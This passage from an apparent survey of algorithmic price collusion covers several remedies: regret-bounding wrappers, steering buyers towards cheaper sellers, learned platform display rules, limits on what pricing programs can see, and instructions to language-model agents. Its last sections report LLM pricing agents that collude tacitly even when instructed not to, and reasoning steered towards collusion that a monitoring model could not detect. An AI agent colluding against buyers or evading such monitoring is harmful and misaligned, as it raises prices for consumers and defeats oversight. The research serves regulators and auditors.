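If all sellers use wrappers, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, and the regulator does not have to read or test the original programs. It would still have to check that the wrappers are running and that sellers have entered their true costs, because inflated costs can hide collusive prices, as they can in a regret audit. The wrapper also has to experiment to learn what other prices would earn. Chassang and Ortner prove nothing about how long this takes, and they leave open whether wrappers would work in realistic simulations.

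A wrapper would also stop sellers from lawfully setting prices with the future in mind. For example, a manufacturer whose costs fall with experience may sensibly charge little at first to build up sales, and one with a backlog of orders may charge more than would maximise its current profit. In the baseline market, a wrapper would move the price of a seller that was building market share from 1.20 up towards 1.47, and buyers would pay more.

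Letting the wrapper count future profits would solve this problem but could bring punishment back, since a high price may look valuable only because it avoids retaliation. Chassang and Ortner suggest that a seller might be allowed to count future profits only if it assumes it cannot influence its rivals' behaviour. They have not worked out how to build this into a wrapper.

### Steering buyers towards cheaper sellers

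Platforms such as Amazon decide which offers buyers see, and can use this power to reward price cuts. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies two ways of doing so. One is price-directed prominence, in which buyers see only the cheapest seller or sellers. To be seen, competing sellers cut their prices to cost, but buyers have less variety. In theory, buyers gain on balance if the platform shows more than about 37 percent of the products. If the sellers are instead patient enough to keep colluding fully, buyers lose however many products the platform hides.

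The dynamic version of the rule makes price cuts harder to punish. Only the cheapest seller is displayed, and it keeps that position until it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose two sellers in the baseline market cannot charge less than their cost of 1, and the margin is 0.30. A seller can win the display with a small price cut, then drop to 1.30 and keep the display permanently, because no rival can go more than 0.30 lower. It then earns 0.283 per round, while each seller would average 0.276 if they shared the display at the monopoly price, so undercutting is more profitable than colluding however patient the sellers are.

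Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on pairs of Q-learners, in the baseline market and in one where buyers saw the products as nearly identical. The table compares the results with those from the same markets without steering. The last column covers 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with the rule applied to 70 percent of buyers.

| Rule and market | Price | Buyers' surplus | Combinations in which buyers gained |
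|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest seller shown, baseline | −7% | −7% | 13% |
| Cheapest seller shown, similar products | −8% | +35% | 83% |
| Dynamic rule, baseline | −18% | +25% | 68% |
| Dynamic rule, similar products | −15% | +75% | 80% |

The price and surplus figures for the dynamic rule are from simulations in which it covered 96 or 99 percent of buyers, the shares at which it worked best. When the rule covered all buyers, much of the gain disappeared, probably because learning was difficult for the sellers' programs when a seller that no buyer could see earned nothing at a wide range of prices. When the programs could also observe which seller held the display, the best gain for buyers in the baseline market rose to 50 percent.

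In the baseline market, the dynamic rule lowered the average price from 1.68 to about 1.38, below the ordinary competitive price of 1.47. With similar products, the price was still about 1.48, far above the competitive price of 1.10. In the published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) conclude that large gains may require rules that depend on past prices and treat sellers unequally.

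These experiments cover only Q-learners, and steering could work differently with other programs. Showing every buyer only the cheapest seller turns a logit market into one where only that seller can make sales. Mean-based learners would then price close to cost, but the market would also have collusive Bertrand-type CCEs. In the most profitable of these, the average price in the baseline market would be about 1.52, slightly above the competitive price without steering.

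A platform may also have little reason to lower prices if it takes a share of sales revenue. With the dynamic rule applied to 70 percent of buyers in the baseline market, revenue would hold steady only if each 1 percent gain in buyers' surplus attracted 2 percent more shoppers. *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* (Courthoud, 2021) studies a platform that learns which products to promote to maximise its own profit. The platform hinders collusion if its fees align its interests more with those of buyers, as a fee per sale does, and helps collusion if they align its interests more with those of sellers, as a share of sellers' profits does.

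### Platforms that learn their own rules

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Mibuari and colleagues (2022) trained a platform to find a rule for which sellers to display, instead of designing the rule by hand. The platform sets a price threshold and shows every seller at or below it, so buyers need not lose variety. In each training episode, the platform received a reward equal to the buyers' surplus only after two Q-learning sellers had adapted to its rule for about 50,000 rounds. When the platform learned alongside the sellers and received a reward every round, it did no better than the dynamic rule of Johnson and colleagues.

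By the end of training, the platform showed both sellers to buyers, and both charged about 1.24, the lowest price that covered their cost on a coarse grid of allowed prices. Buyers' surplus was about 0.94, compared with 0.72 at the ordinary competitive price. The platform did equally well in training without access to the inner workings of the sellers' programs.

This remedy works like a price cap and fails in the same way. A fixed threshold performed very badly when the sellers' cost rose from 1 to 1.38 or 1.67, because it shut out sellers that could not afford to charge so little. Brero and colleagues got better results from a threshold that varied with the sellers' current prices, after exposing the platform to random prices during training. This threshold let in sellers with higher prices when costs were high and still limited collusion when the cost was 1.

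### New sellers and unlike programs

Attracting more sellers lowers the highest prices that a CCE allows and forces established sellers to share their profits with an entrant that has not yet learned to cooperate. Chassang and Ortner suggest subsidies for entrants or advance commitments to buy from them. Since subsidies are expensive, they may make sense only after an authority has found collusion that it cannot remedy more cheaply. Preventing mergers could also help, but most merger analysis uses models that assume sellers don't collude.

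Using different algorithms is a less dependable way to prevent high prices. Mixing UCB with other algorithms lowered prices in tests by Bichler and colleagues, but Lee found that mixing language models did not reliably disrupt collusion. A learning algorithm and a rival committed to a strategy also produce high prices together, even though they are different programs.

### Limiting what programs can see

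The broadest restriction is a ban on pricing software. Hartline and colleagues object that San Francisco's ban on automated rent-setting also blocks programs that would make the rental market more competitive. A narrower ban on pooling competitors' confidential data would remove the shared data at issue in the RealPage and Atlantic City cases, although sellers may then estimate demand less accurately.

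Preventing programs from seeing rivals' public prices can lower prices by making punishment and imitation harder, but it can also raise them by leaving sellers with the mistaken demand estimates that Wu and Zeevi studied. It would not affect a seller committed to a fixed distribution of prices. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* identified another way one firm can lead to high prices. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) builds on it to argue that a firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices without any coordination.

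Hartline and colleagues object in principle to the broadest restriction, a ban on all implicit exchange of information between programs. Their argument, published in July 2026, rests on the information-value-free equilibrium, a correlated equilibrium in which any player could ignore the mediator and play its best fixed action without earning less.

The rock-paper-scissors game with penalized ties shows the difference. A mediator who avoids ties gives each player an average of 0. A player who always chose rock against the same opponent would average −2, so following the instructions gains the player 2 per round, and the equilibrium is not information-value-free. Every Nash equilibrium is information-value-free, because the players choose independently and one player's choice reveals nothing about another's.

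A computer with both players' payoff tables can find an information-value-free equilibrium quickly. For each pair of actions, one per player, it solves a linear programme that assumes those are the players' best fixed actions. The nine-price game requires at most 81 such programmes.

Hartline and colleagues prove that learning programs cannot always reach an information-value-free equilibrium. Their theorem concerns a no-swap-regret learner that faces a "smooth" learner, which abandons a slightly worse action gradually instead of all at once. For every sufficiently long run, there is a game in which the record of play stays at least a fixed distance from any such equilibrium. Exponential weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and online gradient ascent are all smooth, and so are the no-swap-regret algorithms built from them with Blum and Mansour's method.

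In the proof, the smooth learner's behaviour shifts slowly because its actions earn almost the same. The no-swap-regret learner has to respond to this shift, as in the earlier three-action example where payoffs changed halfway through. It then earns more than any fixed action would have, so its choices carry valuable information. Hartline and colleagues infer that a regulator who banned all such information would also ban learning that finds competitive prices.

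The inference is sound against a ban that broad, but the theorem concerns specially constructed games. In the nine-price game, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, so two no-swap-regret learners would approach an outcome in which information has no value. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their worst case may be unrepresentative, but reply that a blanket ban would still do harm in markets where competitive learning creates valuable information.

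The theorem also has little bearing on confidential data. Its learners see only what their own actions would have earned, and the valuable information is a correlation that builds up as they play. A vendor that pools signed leases gives landlords facts about their competitors that they could not get from their own results. Banning that service would not restrict any learner in the theorem, and Hartline and colleagues themselves want closer scrutiny of such data flows.

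Hiding rivals' public prices from sellers could make competitive learning much slower, though not impossible. A seller that sees these prices and knows the demand curve can calculate what its other prices would have earned, instead of having to experiment.

### Telling language models not to collude

A seller that uses a language model can instruct it not to collude, but tests of this have had conflicting results. Keppo and colleagues told two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents to avoid tacit collusion, without saying how. The average price fell from 1.80 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1 and 29 percent below the competitive price. At 1.04, each seller earns about 0.02 per round and could earn 0.08 by raising its price to 1.33. The instruction stopped collusion by making the agents bad at earning profits, so a seller would have a strong incentive to remove it.

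*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) also tested DeepSeek-R1 agents under logit demand, but found that tacit collusion persisted even when the instructions prohibited it. Differences in wording or model size might explain the conflicting results. Until someone tests this, a regulator cannot rely on such instructions.

The same paper reports steering the agents' written reasoning towards either extreme collusion or strong competition. Another language model that read the reasoning could not detect the difference. The paper also found preliminary evidence that steering towards competition carried over to other situations. It therefore proposes that firms obtain certification based on how their agents price in representative tests. The certificate would have to cover an agent's instructions as well as its model, since Fish and colleagues substantially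 changed GPT-4's prices by rewording a few sentences.

Sellers can also search for prompts that make collusion easier. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatically revising the agents' prompts led to more stable tacit collusion, which carried over to new markets. But the resulting strategies were in plain language, so an auditor could read them.

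Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a warning with two remedies that change the market itself. The experiment used DeepSeek-V3.1 and both versions of the instructions from Fish and colleagues, with 21 runs of each. Without any remedy, prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the first version and 29 percent with the second. The remedies had the following effects:

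- A warning in the prompt reduced pricing above the competitive level but did not eliminate it.
- A penalty based on expected damages brought prices with the first version close to the competitive level, and the two versions no longer differed significantly.
- An additional active seller had the strongest effect. With both versions, prices fell below the competitive level calculated for a market with that seller in it.

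Garra based the penalty on a 2005 model by Harrington, in which a fixed fine does not change a cartel's long-run price but damages that grow with the overcharge reduce it. An authority would need to know the competitive price to set such damages, and under current American law it would generally also have to prove an agreement. The DeepSeek agents colluded less than the GPT-4 agents even before the remedies were applied, so there was less collusion to reduce.

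### Matching remedies to causes

The table lists the remedies with some support in theory or experiments for each cause of high prices.

| Cause of high prices | Remedies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret learners follow a collusive CCE | No-swap-regret or mean-based algorithms; wrappers; more sellers | With two sellers, both must comply |
| One seller commits to high prices | Low swap regret for both sellers, or for at least two in a larger market | Rules for software miss sellers that set prices by hand |
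| Far-sighted programs punish price cuts | Wrappers; dynamic steering of buyers; hiding rivals' prices | Wrappers also block lawful foresight |
| Similar programs make linked errors | Different algorithms; more random exploration; wrappers | Exploration costs sellers profit |
| Sellers leave rivals' prices out of their demand estimates | Access to rivals' public prices; more exploration | Far-sighted programs can use the same prices to punish |
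| Language-model agents avoid undercutting | More sellers; damages that grow with the overcharge; hiding rivals' prices | Evidence comes from small experiments |
| A vendor pools competitors' confidential data | A ban on pooling; scrutiny of shared vendors | No effect on programs that learn separately |
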